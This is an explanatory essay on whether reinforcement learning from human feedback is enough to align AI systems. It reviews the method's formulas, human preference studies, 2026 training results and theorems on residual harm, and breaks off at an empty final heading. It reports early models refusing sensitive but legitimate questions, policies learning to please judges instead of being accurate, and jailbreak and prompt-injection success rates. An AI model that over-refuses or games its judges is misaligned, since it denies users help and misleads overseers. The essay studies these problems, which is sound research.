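# Is reinforcement learning from human feedback enough to align AI systems?

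## What RLHF is and what it would mean for it to be enough

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare answers, and a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer. Its predictions serve as a numerical score, called the reward, and the first model learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning) to give answers that score well. OpenAI trained ChatGPT this way in 2022, and Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia have used the method since. RLHF is one of the main techniques for alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend.

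The modern form of RLHF goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which used simulated robots and Atari games. Nobody knows how to write down a reward for a task like scrambling an egg, and a reward that is nearly right tends to produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what people wanted. The researchers therefore learned the reward from human choices. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long, and picked the better clip in each pair, which took three to five seconds. About an hour of feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. People judged less than 1% of what the robots and game players did in training, because the learned reward was used in place of their judgement the rest of the time. Christiano and colleagues meant the method for tasks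 where people can recognise good behaviour even if they cannot demonstrate it.

### The pipeline

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* and called the result InstructGPT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), still under revision in November 2026, treats their recipe as canonical.

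RLHF starts from a base model, a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text. A base model has learned a great deal but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert notes that, given "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?" because that extends the pattern.

Supervised fine-tuning comes next. Contractors write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model learns to imitate those answers word by word. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts. The model now answers questions, but nothing in its training so far indicates which of two plausible answers is better, or what to avoid.

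Human comparisons supply that information. The model produces several answers to one prompt, and a contractor ranks them. Ouyang and colleagues showed each contractor four to nine answers at a time, so a single ranking could yield as many as 36 pairwise comparisons. Their training contractors agreed about 73% of the time, so the data contain plenty of disagreement and error.

Reinforcement learning needs far more scored answers than people could supply, so a reward model scores the answers instead. Ouyang and colleagues took a fine-tuned model, removed the layer that outputs words, and trained the rest to output a single number for each prompt and answer. Training raises the number for preferred answers relative to rejected ones.

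In the last step, reinforcement learning changes the fine-tuned model, now called the policy. The policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The loop also needs a frozen copy of the policy from before this step, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of the same book. The algorithm uses this copy to calculate the KL penalty, which penalises the policy for moving its answer probabilities away from where they started. The penalty is meant to limit over-optimisation, in which the learned reward keeps rising after true quality has stopped improving. No person judges answers during this step, and the 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used for it had no human labels. Developers can afterwards collect fresh comparisons of the new policy's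 answers, retrain the reward model and repeat the process.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) optimises the same objective without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop, by training the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. With AI feedback, a model makes the comparisons or gives the scores instead of people, often following written principles. "Preference training" is the usual term for RLHF and similar methods that learn from comparisons.

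### The formulas

The reward model rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Each answer has a reward r, and

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give σ(0) = 50%. A reward gap of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings determines the chance that one beats the other. They also allowed for a 10% chance that the rater chooses at random, because people make mistakes even on easy comparisons. The prediction then becomes 0.9 × σ(r_A − r_B) + 0.05, which never exceeds 95%.

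Training fits the reward model by minimising −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected), averaged over the comparisons. If the model scores the preferred answer 1 point higher than the rejected one, the loss on that pair is 0.31; if it scores the preferred answer 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31.

The formula uses only the differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward changes no prediction. A reward model can therefore learn that A beats B without learning whether A is any good. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point themselves, shifting the rewards so that their contractors' own answers averaged zero. The size of a gap measures how reliably people pick A over B, not how much better A is. Suppose a tidier layout wins 95% of comparisons, while avoiding a subtle but dangerous error wins 55%, because most raters miss the error. The reward gap is then about 2.9 for the tidier layout and 0.2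 for avoiding the error, however much harm the error could do.

With the reward model in hand, reinforcement learning searches for the policy π that maximises

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is the policy before reinforcement learning and β is the weight of the penalty. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the sum over all possible answers y of π(y) × log(π(y) / π_ref(y)). It is zero when the two policies give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the probabilities diverge.

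This problem has an exact solution. Let Z be the sum over all answers of π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β), and let π\*(y) be π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Substituting r(y) = β log(π\*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z into the objective and collecting terms leaves

β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π\*).

Since β log Z is a constant and a KL divergence is never negative, the objective peaks where π equals π\*. So the ideal policy is

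π(y) proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β).

Each answer's new probability is its starting probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Here is the arithmetic for three possible answers and β = 1.

| Answer | Starting probability | Reward | Probability × e^reward | Final probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.38 |
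| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.739 | 0.34 |

C has the highest reward, and its probability more than triples, but it still ends up slightly less likely than B because it started at only 0.1. A has the lowest reward but still comes up more than a quarter of the time. Expected reward rises from 0.5 to 1.06 and the KL penalty is 0.30, for a net score of about 0.77. A policy that always gave C would get a reward of 2 but a penalty of log(1/0.1) = 2.30, for a net score of −0.30, which is worse than leaving the model unchanged. The outcome depends heavily on β. Halving it to 0.5 changes the final probabilities of A, B and C to about 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66.

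On this account, RLHF reweights answers that the starting model could already give. An answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero, and a bad answer that starts with some probability becomes rarer but doesn't disappear, as long as its reward is finite. Real training only approximates this, because the policy is a neural network that changes in small steps on a limited set of prompts. The formula doesn't determine what the policy does on other prompts. That depends on how its training generalises, which has to be tested by experiment.

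### Where RLHF stands in 2026

RLHF is now one part of a longer process. Lambert divides post-training, which follows the initial training on text, into supervised fine-tuning, preference training, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The last uses tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems or code that has to pass tests, so human preferences don't affect the score. In several recipes from 2026, developers also train specialist models and then merge their skills into a single model.

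Reinforcement learning has meanwhile become a much larger share of training. In a December lecture, *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) compares the processor hours that developers spent on it with the hours they spent on initial training. The ratio was about 5% for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model of January 2025, and above 170% for Beam, which Reflection AI introduced in October 2026. These figures cover all reinforcement learning, with no separate number for preference training. Human comparisons are still in use. In its September 2026 system card (a safety report that accompanies a release) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lists "preference selection" among its crowd workers' jobs.

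When a current assistant behaves well or badly, the behaviour comes from a mixture of methods, and how much of it is due to RLHF is uncertain. The cleanest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers vary the RLHF step and keep everything else the same. Most commercial developers publish too little about their training for outsiders to do this with their newest models, so cleaner results are more likely to concern older or smaller models.

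### Three tests of "enough"

The question of whether RLHF is enough combines several demands that require different kinds of evidence, so this section separates them into three tests.

One test of whether RLHF is enough is whether a model behaves well in ordinary use, when people use it as expected. Ouyang and colleagues count a model as aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless, meaning that it helps users with their tasks, does not fabricate or mislead, and does not cause physical, psychological or social harm. They acknowledge that measuring honesty in the strict sense would require comparing a model's statements with its beliefs, which they could not do, so they measured truthfulness instead. They also write that their procedure aligned GPT-3 to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and they do not claim to have aligned it to "human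 values" in general. Whether a model passes this test therefore depends on whose standard is used.

The obvious test is to have people compare a model's responses to typical prompts. Developers also measure whether a model can decline harmful requests without refusing legitimate ones. For example, Anthropic (2026) gave Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October, 300 harmful and 300 legitimate requests about elections. The model responded safely to every harmful request and refused one legitimate request (0.33%).

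**Durability** is whether the good behaviour holds in new situations, under hostile prompting and after further training. New situations include languages, topics and kinds of task that the comparisons never covered. Hostile prompting includes jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the model will read. Further training may come from an outsider who wants to remove the safeguards, a customer who adapts the model for a harmless purpose, or the developer. Developers routinely do this. Tülu 3, an openly documented model that Lambert helped to build, goes through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards after preference training, so whatever the preference training instilled has to survive that later stage.

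Results on this test are usually reported as a success rate for attackers, which means little without knowing how much effort they made. On a prompt injection benchmark that Anthropic reports, attackers who had up to 15 attempts succeeded 83.2% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.1% of the time against Haiku 5.5. Durability can therefore differ greatly between two models from the same developer, though these results don't show what caused the difference.

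**Hard-to-judge work.** Does the model behave well on tasks whose results people cannot judge reliably? The 2017 condition matters again here. Anyone can see within two seconds whether a simulated robot has done a backflip. But in Microsoft AI training figures reproduced in Lambert's November talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026), the median software engineering attempt lasted 93 minutes and took 249 turns. Someone asked to choose between two such attempts would have to rely on summaries, test results and how finished the work looks.

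If judges miss a flaw, their comparisons don't penalize it, so the reward model doesn't learn to penalize it and the policy doesn't learn to avoid it. The formulas don't correct for this, because r estimates what people prefer when they compare answers. At best, the policy would carry over honesty and care from easy tasks to hard ones, and at worst it would learn to produce whatever convinces the judges. To find out which happens, an experimenter needs information the judges lack, such as the correct answers to the questions being judged.

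### Fragile or insufficient

A model trained with RLHF can fall short on these tests in two ways. RLHF is fragile if the good behaviour it produces is easily undone or fails when the situation changes slightly. It is insufficient if the behaviour is real but leaves safety needs that only other methods can meet.

The durability test decides whether RLHF is fragile, and the result depends mostly on what counts as "easily" and "slight". Enough retraining will remove almost any behaviour from a neural network, so removing a model's refusals is weak evidence of fragility. The evidence would be strong if a hundred harmless training examples were enough to remove them, or if the model complied with a request it had refused once the user put it in the past tense or in another language. Evidence against fragility would be good behaviour in languages and tasks absent from the comparisons, or attacks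 that require more and more skill and time. It also matters how RLHF compares with other training methods. If models with only supervised fine-tuning break just as easily, the weakness is in fine-tuning generally, and replacing RLHF with another form of it would gain nothing.

The hard-to-judge test bears most directly on whether RLHF is insufficient. It would clearly show insufficiency if training on fallible judgements raised the judges' approval but left accuracy unchanged, and some addition, such as better tools for the judges, closed the gap. Durability results can also show insufficiency. An attack success rate of 7.1% within 15 attempts is hard to call fragile, but it is too high for an assistant that can send money or delete files with no other protection. It would count against insufficiency if RLHF alone did as well as RLHF combined with monitoring, filters and other safeguards.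 That result would have to include hard-to-judge work, since equal performance on easy prompts doesn't rule out serious gaps elsewhere.

RLHF can be both fragile and insufficient in the same model, but the two problems call for different remedies. If RLHF is fragile, the training itself needs to change, because any safeguards added around it would depend on behaviour that can be undone. If it is sound but insufficient, developers have reason to keep it and add what it lacks. Both criticisms assume that the model behaves well in ordinary use, since otherwise there would be no good behaviour to undo or supplement.

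## Human comparison studies of instruction following and harmlessness

Most of the evidence that RLHF improves behaviour in ordinary use comes from studies in which people read several answers to one prompt and choose the best. OpenAI and Anthropic published the three main ones between 2020 and 2022. The models are weak by current standards, but the researchers described each training step in detail that commercial developers now rarely publish.

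### Following instructions

In the earliest of these studies, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models on a single task, summarising Reddit posts. They fine-tuned the models on summaries written by the posters, then applied RLHF with about 65,000 human comparisons. They mainly measured how often people preferred a model's summary to the poster's own. People preferred the summaries from an RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only supervised fine-tuning.

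Some of this gain came from length, because the RLHF models wrote longer summaries, which cover more of a post. Stiennon and colleagues estimate that length explains about a third of the gap between RLHF and supervised training at 6.7 billion parameters. After the researchers controlled for length, people still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries to the posters' own about 65% of the time. The improvement also carried over to news articles, which the model summarised almost as well as a model of the same size fine-tuned on news summaries, despite having no training on news itself.

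Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from one task to nearly anything OpenAI's customers asked for. About 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test, wrote the demonstrations and ranked the answers to 33,000 prompts. Nearly half of the prompts asked the model to write something, such as a story, and about 96% were in English. The researchers ran the main test on prompts from customers who had not contributed to the training data.

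The contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. GPT-3 does better with a few-shot prompt, which puts worked examples before the user's request, so two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for a good one. The contractors still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given the best of these prompts. They preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

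InstructGPT's answers were also more accurate than GPT-3's. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, although the 1.3-billion-parameter version did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size.

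Training the largest InstructGPT model added 60 petaflop/s-days of computation to the 3,640 already used to train GPT-3, an increase of under 2%. One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day.

A model could win such votes by catering to the tastes of the 40 people who trained it. Ouyang and colleagues therefore hired a second group who had supplied no training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. They also split the training contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These reward models predicted the choices of people in their training data 72.4% of the time and the choices of the left-out group 69.6% of the time. So the result doesn't depend on particular individuals. But the second group came through the same hiring companies, and we can't infer much from either check about how people in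 general would vote.

### Harmlessness

InstructGPT's safety results were much weaker. Ouyang and colleagues gave the models the openings of sentences, many of them offensive, and measured how toxic the continuations were. With an added instruction to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic continuations than GPT-3. Without that instruction, it had no advantage. When the researchers asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's.

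InstructGPT also showed no improvement over GPT-3 on bias, which the researchers measured by how unevenly each model divided its probability between paired sentences that can reveal a stereotype. InstructGPT's split became less even when it was instructed to be respectful. The researchers suspect that the instruction made the model more certain of its choices generally, whether or not they matched a stereotype.

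These results fit a model that has learned to do what the user asks, which is what the training data rewarded. When the contractors ranked answers for training, they put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. The researchers asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. The researchers also left refusals for later work, and 0.4% of the reward model's training prompts contained an explicit safety constraint. The gap between InstructGPT's helpfulness and its safety is therefore partly due to the data rather than the method.

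In Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowd workers chat with models of up to 52 billion parameters and choose between two replies at each turn. In some conversations, the workers asked for help and chose the more helpful and honest reply. In others, they tried to provoke the model into causing harm (red teaming) and chose the more harmful reply, so that training could push the model towards the other one. The initial data contained 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness.

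Models trained with RLHF for helpfulness alone were far easier to provoke than models trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The models trained for both were still very helpful and did much less harm. This is good evidence that RLHF can teach harmlessness, at least against the kinds of provocation crowd workers devised.

Helpfulness and harmlessness do conflict, though. Bai and colleagues trained a series of reward models on 42,000 comparisons each, varying the share of harmlessness data from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. A reward model trained on only one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other kind. It would have scored about 50% if the aims were unrelated, so the lower score means it systematically favoured the wrong reply. For example, a reward model trained only for helpfulness will tend to favour the reply that gives a bank robber a plan.

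Training on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data solved most of this problem, particularly in larger models. When the researchers gave the harmlessness data ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for the smallest reward model and 1.5% for the largest. They suggest that large models are better at telling harmful requests from reasonable ones and can apply a different standard to each.

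The conflict also affected the policies. Many early versions gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive question, and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attribute this to how they collected the data. Scoring well on harmlessness by refusing is easier than learning to be helpful, so the policy became very good at refusing before it became good at helping. Because the workers always chose the more harmful reply and continued the conversation from there, the data rarely included very good responses to harmful requests, such as explaining the problem and talking the person out of it. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning partly fixed this.

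### The alignment tax

Alignment training can make a model worse at other tasks, an effect known as the alignment tax. If the effect is large, developers have a reason to skip the training. Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF lowered GPT-3's scores on reading comprehension, common-sense sentence completion and French-to-English translation.

Their remedy was to keep some of the original training going during reinforcement learning. In the notation used earlier, the policy then maximises

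expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref) + γ × expected log π(x),

where x is a passage from GPT-3's original training text and γ sets how much this term counts. The last term rewards the policy for still predicting ordinary text well. It reduced the losses on every benchmark without making the contractors like the answers any less, and InstructGPT actually overtook GPT-3 on sentence completion. It still trailed on translation and on two reading tests. The researchers also tried simply raising β, to keep the policy closer to its starting point. That cost a lot of reward, and the reading scores never fully recovered. One likely reason is that the KL penalty only measures changes on the prompts used in reinforcement learning, so a policy can stay close to its starting point on customers' requests while drifting on other tasks.

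Bai and colleagues found that the effect of RLHF on a model's abilities depended on the model's size. They applied RLHF to seven models, the smallest with 13 million parameters. The small models lost a good deal of ability, but the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, did better after RLHF when questions came without examples and equally well when examples were included. The same pattern appeared in programming, even though the human comparisons contained hardly any code.

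The two studies mostly used different benchmarks, so Anthropic's result doesn't rule out that RLHF makes large models worse at translation or the reading tests where InstructGPT's scores fell. Anthropic's gains were also modest. On the programming test, giving the original model a good prompt worked slightly better than RLHF, so it's unclear how much of the gains came from reinforcement learning.

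### How much is due to reinforcement learning

Ouyang and colleagues tested both InstructGPT and the model as it was after supervised fine-tuning, which allows a fairly direct comparison. The contractors' preference rose from plain GPT-3 to GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt, then to the fine-tuned model, and was highest for InstructGPT. At 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT to the fine-tuned model 73% of the time.

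Under the Bradley-Terry formula, InstructGPT's 73% win rate over the supervised fine-tuned model corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.0, and its 85% win rate over GPT-3 corresponds to about 1.7. This suggests that RLHF supplied a bit more than half of the total improvement and supervised fine-tuning supplied the rest. The estimate is rough because the formula assumes that reward gaps add up, and in this study they don't quite. The same arithmetic predicts that InstructGPT would win 87% of the time against a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN, a large collection of public language tasks, but it won 78%.

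A more serious problem with crediting reinforcement learning is that the RLHF step added human rankings on 33,000 prompts as well as a new algorithm. The fine-tuned model never had those rankings. Perhaps the contractors could have produced a similar gain by writing more demonstrations in the hours they spent ranking. Stiennon and colleagues raise this problem and say they couldn't afford to test it. They expect comparisons to work better in the long run because good demonstrations become very hard to write for difficult tasks, while judging may remain feasible.

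Researchers at Meta made the strongest case for demonstrations. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on just 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, with no reinforcement learning. Crowd workers compared its answers with those of commercial models on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%. The researchers proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", concluding that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities from its initial training on text, and that alignment mainly teaches it which format and style to use with people.

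LIMA shows that a small number of good demonstrations can achieve a lot. But it is weak evidence about reinforcement learning, because LIMA and DaVinci003 started from different base models, and the researchers never applied RLHF to LIMA to see what it would add. LIMA was also much less impressive on safety. Only 13 of its 1,000 training examples involved harmful requests, and it responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, including only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It was more likely to answer unsafely when the prompt only implied the malicious intent. These samples are very small, but they suggest that models need fewer examples to learn style than safety.

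Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, went further and did no training. Their method, URIAL, puts a short set of rules and three sample conversations before the user's question, about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in all. They had OpenAI's models mark the answers out of 5. The 70-billion-parameter base model of Llama 2 scored 4.74 with URIAL, while Meta's own RLHF version scored 4.67. At 7 billion parameters, the RLHF version scored higher, 4.47 to 4.33, and most of its lead came from safety, where it scored 5.00 against 4.29. Adding five more examples raised URIAL's safety score to 4.97 but lowered all its other scores.

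To see what training had changed, Lin and colleagues also took answers from the 7-billion-parameter RLHF model and checked, token by token, what the base model would have written next. Both models ranked the same token first in 77.7% of places. The differences were mainly in phrases such as "Thank you" or "However", and in refusals and safety warnings, rather than in facts. But RLHF also influenced the sample conversations, because the researchers modelled their style on answers from ChatGPT and similar assistants. URIAL therefore shows that a prompt can reproduce that style once somebody knows what people like, but not that the researchers could have found the style without human feedback.

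The results held up only partly on MT-Bench, a more established test in which GPT-4 marks two-part conversations out of 10. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) reported in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* that the developers' own tuned models had higher average scores than the matching base models with URIAL in every pair. The base version of GPT-4 scored 6.50 with URIAL, and the tuned version scored 8.99. Most of that difference came from the follow-up question, where the scores were 5.04 and 9.03. URIAL's examples contain no follow-ups. Adding some raised a small Llama model's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44, although its tuned version scored 7.73.

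Zhao and colleagues also traced some of URIAL's success to its settings for choosing the next word. With those settings, one base model scored 6.61 without any sample conversations and 7.00 with them. With other settings, the unprompted base model's scores varied widely, while the tuned model did about equally well across settings. A test that gives the base model its best settings can miss this benefit of tuning. However, some of the tuned models had only supervised fine-tuning, so these results favour training over prompting but provide little evidence about RLHF in particular.

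*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) disputes the claim that alignment is mostly style. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on LIMA's 1,000 examples and others on 1,000 examples of a particular task, either school mathematics or questions that take several steps to answer. The task examples worked far better. This suggests that post-training can improve a model's performance as well as its style, though the training here was again supervised.

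Bai and colleagues had already wondered whether RLHF teaches a model new skills or steers it towards things it can already do. They found that for much of training, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. A policy that has changed only slightly would show this pattern, because a small change of size d increases the reward in proportion to d and the KL divergence in proportion to d². This suggests that most of their training adjusted existing behaviour, as one would expect if RLHF mainly reweights answers the starting model could already give.

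*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) makes this idea precise using the length of the shortest program that gets a model to a given level of performance on a task. Base models could often perform strongly in mathematics, translation or instruction following, but getting them to do so could take a program of megabytes or even gigabytes. After post-training, less than a kilobyte was enough. On this view, the ability mostly comes from the initial training, and post-training makes it easy to use, which matters a great deal to someone who types a one-line question.

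### Scores after each stage in 2026

Developers of open models now sometimes publish more current data, with scores after each stage of training. *EngGPT2*, a technical report from March 2026, describes a model trained with supervised fine-tuning and then APO, a form of preference training similar to DPO. MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Redux test broad knowledge, and AIME is a mathematics competition for American high school students.

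| Test | Before post-training | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU-Pro | 50.4 | 50.7 | 57.3 |
| MMLU-Redux | 66.8 | 73.2 | 75.5 |
| AIME 2026 | 47 | 53 | 70 |

The developers credit preference training with the biggest improvement. This is true for MMLU-Pro and AIME, but on MMLU-Redux supervised fine-tuning added 6.4 points and preference training added 2.3.

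*WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect a model's training data, found an even steeper rise in the models it trained for that purpose. Accuracy on AIME was 3.33% after supervised fine-tuning, 26.67% after DPO and 40.00% after reinforcement learning. A year's AIME has 30 problems, so these figures probably correspond to 1, 8 and 12 correct answers. The upward trend is clear enough, but the size of each increase is uncertain with so few problems.

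The order of the stages has also become less fixed. In October, a group of Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released two models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, described in *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026). The group used supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and only then DPO. The finished models beat their predecessors on nearly every benchmark, but they also had trillions of tokens of extra initial training, so we can't tell how much DPO added. DPO used AI feedback from a judge model instead of human comparisons, so the results aren't direct evidence about human judgements.

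Preference training doesn't always help. *AD4EDU* (2026) tested one form of it, DPO, on a narrow task, describing the visuals in university lectures for people who can't see them. In direct comparisons, the DPO model did not reliably beat the supervised model it started from. It came first only in scores from an AI judge, with 6.32 against 5.37. An AI judge had also ranked the training examples, so the model may have learned to score higher with such judges without describing lectures any better.

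Even where scores rise, a stage-by-stage table can mislead. Each stage starts from the model produced by the previous one, so a gain after DPO may depend on the earlier training. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) addresses this by comparing five routes: supervised fine-tuning alone, supervised fine-tuning followed by either DPO or reinforcement learning, and supervised fine-tuning followed by both in either order. The reports on EngGPT2 and WildTrace each cover only one route. They make it likely that preference training still adds something to current open models, but they don't separate the effect of the method from the effects of its data and the training order. Their scores also measure ability, not harmlessness.

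### What preference votes cannot show

Human comparisons measure only whether people prefer one model's answers to another's. GPT-3 was a weak baseline, so InstructGPT could win 85% of the time and still make basic mistakes. When Ouyang and colleagues asked it why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it accepted the premise and wrote a paragraph of theories from supposed experts. It also hedged on simple questions. The researchers suspect the comparisons caused this, because they had told the contractors to reward humility about what one knows.

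Votes also miss whatever the voters don't check. Bai and colleagues told their crowd workers that "lying isn't helpful", but didn't expect them to check many facts, and the workers often preferred answers with links that didn't work. The workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. The resulting reward model had similar flaws. Given a question about American presidential elections, it scored a polished explanation containing errors much higher than an honest "I don't know". People also tend to favour answers that agree with them, and a vote counts that agreement as quality. Bai and colleagues doubted that RLHF was the best way to make models honest, even though it had improved the models' scores on TruthfulQA.

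Harm is harder still to judge from a single answer, because it often depends on what happens next. InstructGPT's contractors saw a prompt and some answers, but not who had written the prompt or why. At first Ouyang and colleagues asked them to mark answers as potentially harmful. The researchers dropped this question because it required too much guesswork about how people would use the text, and instead asked whether answers contained specific kinds of content, such as violence or insults to a protected group.

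Most of those specific problems were too rare in customers' prompts for the researchers to find significant differences between the models. Tests on ordinary requests can miss rare problems. InstructGPT's test set had 3,196 prompts. Even if a model gave no harmful answers to that many prompts, its true rate of harmful answers could be as high as about 1 in 1,000, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a service that answers a million requests a day would give about a thousand harmful answers daily.

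## Mathematical results on what preference training can guarantee

A mathematical proof can cover every possible prompt, unlike a test on a few thousand. But it applies to an idealised version of training, and real models satisfy its assumptions only to some degree. Researchers have proved some guarantees about RLHF, but more limits on it.

### Reweighting never reaches zero

The ideal policy π\*, as derived earlier, multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r(y)/β) and rescales the results. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats this as applying Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and exp(r(y)/β) as the evidence. Finite evidence can make an answer very unlikely but never impossible, so π\*(y) > 0 wherever π_ref(y) > 0.

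Suppose a model gives a bad answer to a certain prompt once in 1,000 tries, and the reward model scores that answer 5 points below all the others. With β = 1, RLHF changes its probability to

0.001 × e^(−5) / (0.999 + 0.001 × e^(−5)) ≈ 0.0000067,

or about 7 in a million. The bad answer is now almost 150 times rarer, but ten million such queries would still produce about 67 of them.

A gap of 5 points is already large, since under the Bradley-Terry formula it means people reject the bad answer 99.3% of the time. Reducing the probability to one in a billion would take a gap of 13.8, at which people would choose the bad answer about once in a million comparisons. Tens of thousands of comparisons can't measure a preference that strong, although a reward model might extrapolate to it. Lowering β to 0.36 would produce the same probability with a gap of only 5, but it would also amplify every mistake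 in the learned reward. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) describes how the KL penalty can fail to contain such mistakes if the reward model occasionally gives extreme scores.

Removing the bad answer completely would lower the training objective. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) argues that because the best policy still produces some bad outputs, any policy that produces fewer must score worse. The drop can be tiny. In the example above, deleting the bad answer from π\* and rescaling the rest lowers the objective by only about 0.0000067 points. A developer who could identify the bad answer could therefore block it while barely lowering the objective, but it is difficult to identify all such answers in advance.

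*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) contains an identity that leads to the same conclusion by another route. The increase in expected reward from training to the optimum is exactly

β × [KL(π\* ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π\*)].

In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, the two divergences are 0.297 and 0.268, and expected reward rises by their sum, 0.565. The divergence KL(π_ref ‖ π\*) is infinite if π\* gives zero probability to any answer that π_ref can produce, so if the gain in reward is finite, π\* can still produce every answer that π_ref can.

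Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, extend the point beyond one formula. They call a training method support-preserving if every answer that was possible before training remains possible afterwards. They prove that if a model could give harmful answers to a prompt, and training multiplies the probability of each by some positive factor, the total probability of harm stays above zero. This follows because a sum of positive numbers is positive. The conclusion is nearly built into the assumption, so the result's importance depends on which methods satisfy that assumption. Dutt and colleagues classify RLHF and DPO as support-preserving, as long as nothing sets a probability to exactly zero.

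Ordinary language models satisfy this condition. Their last layer turns scores into probabilities with an exponential function, which gives every possible token at least a minute probability. The same is true after supervised fine-tuning, so the result isn't specific to RLHF. The result stops holding if the developer drops the KL penalty. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that the ideal policy then always gives the top-scoring answer. The result can also stop holding after training, since many systems sample only from the most likely tokens, and a filter can block an answer. Real training only approximates the formula, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also points out, so a model's bad answers may be more or less common than the formula predicts.

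The theorem also sets no lower limit on how rare harm can become, so a probability of 10^(−20) satisfies it as well as 1% does. Dutt and colleagues argue that a filter with a limited number of queries to the model cannot remove all the remaining harm, but they only sketch the proofs. A filter that refused every request would remove it, so the claim can hold only for filters that must pass on one of the model's answers. Dutt and colleagues also tested several simple filters. With one, harmful outputs from a small Llama model fell from 42% with one query to 26% with 64, as judged by a keyword rule. The remaining 26% is far more than the theorem requires, so it reflects the quality of the model, the filter and the scoring. They say their results don't show that alignment is impossible.

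### Prompts that bring out what remains

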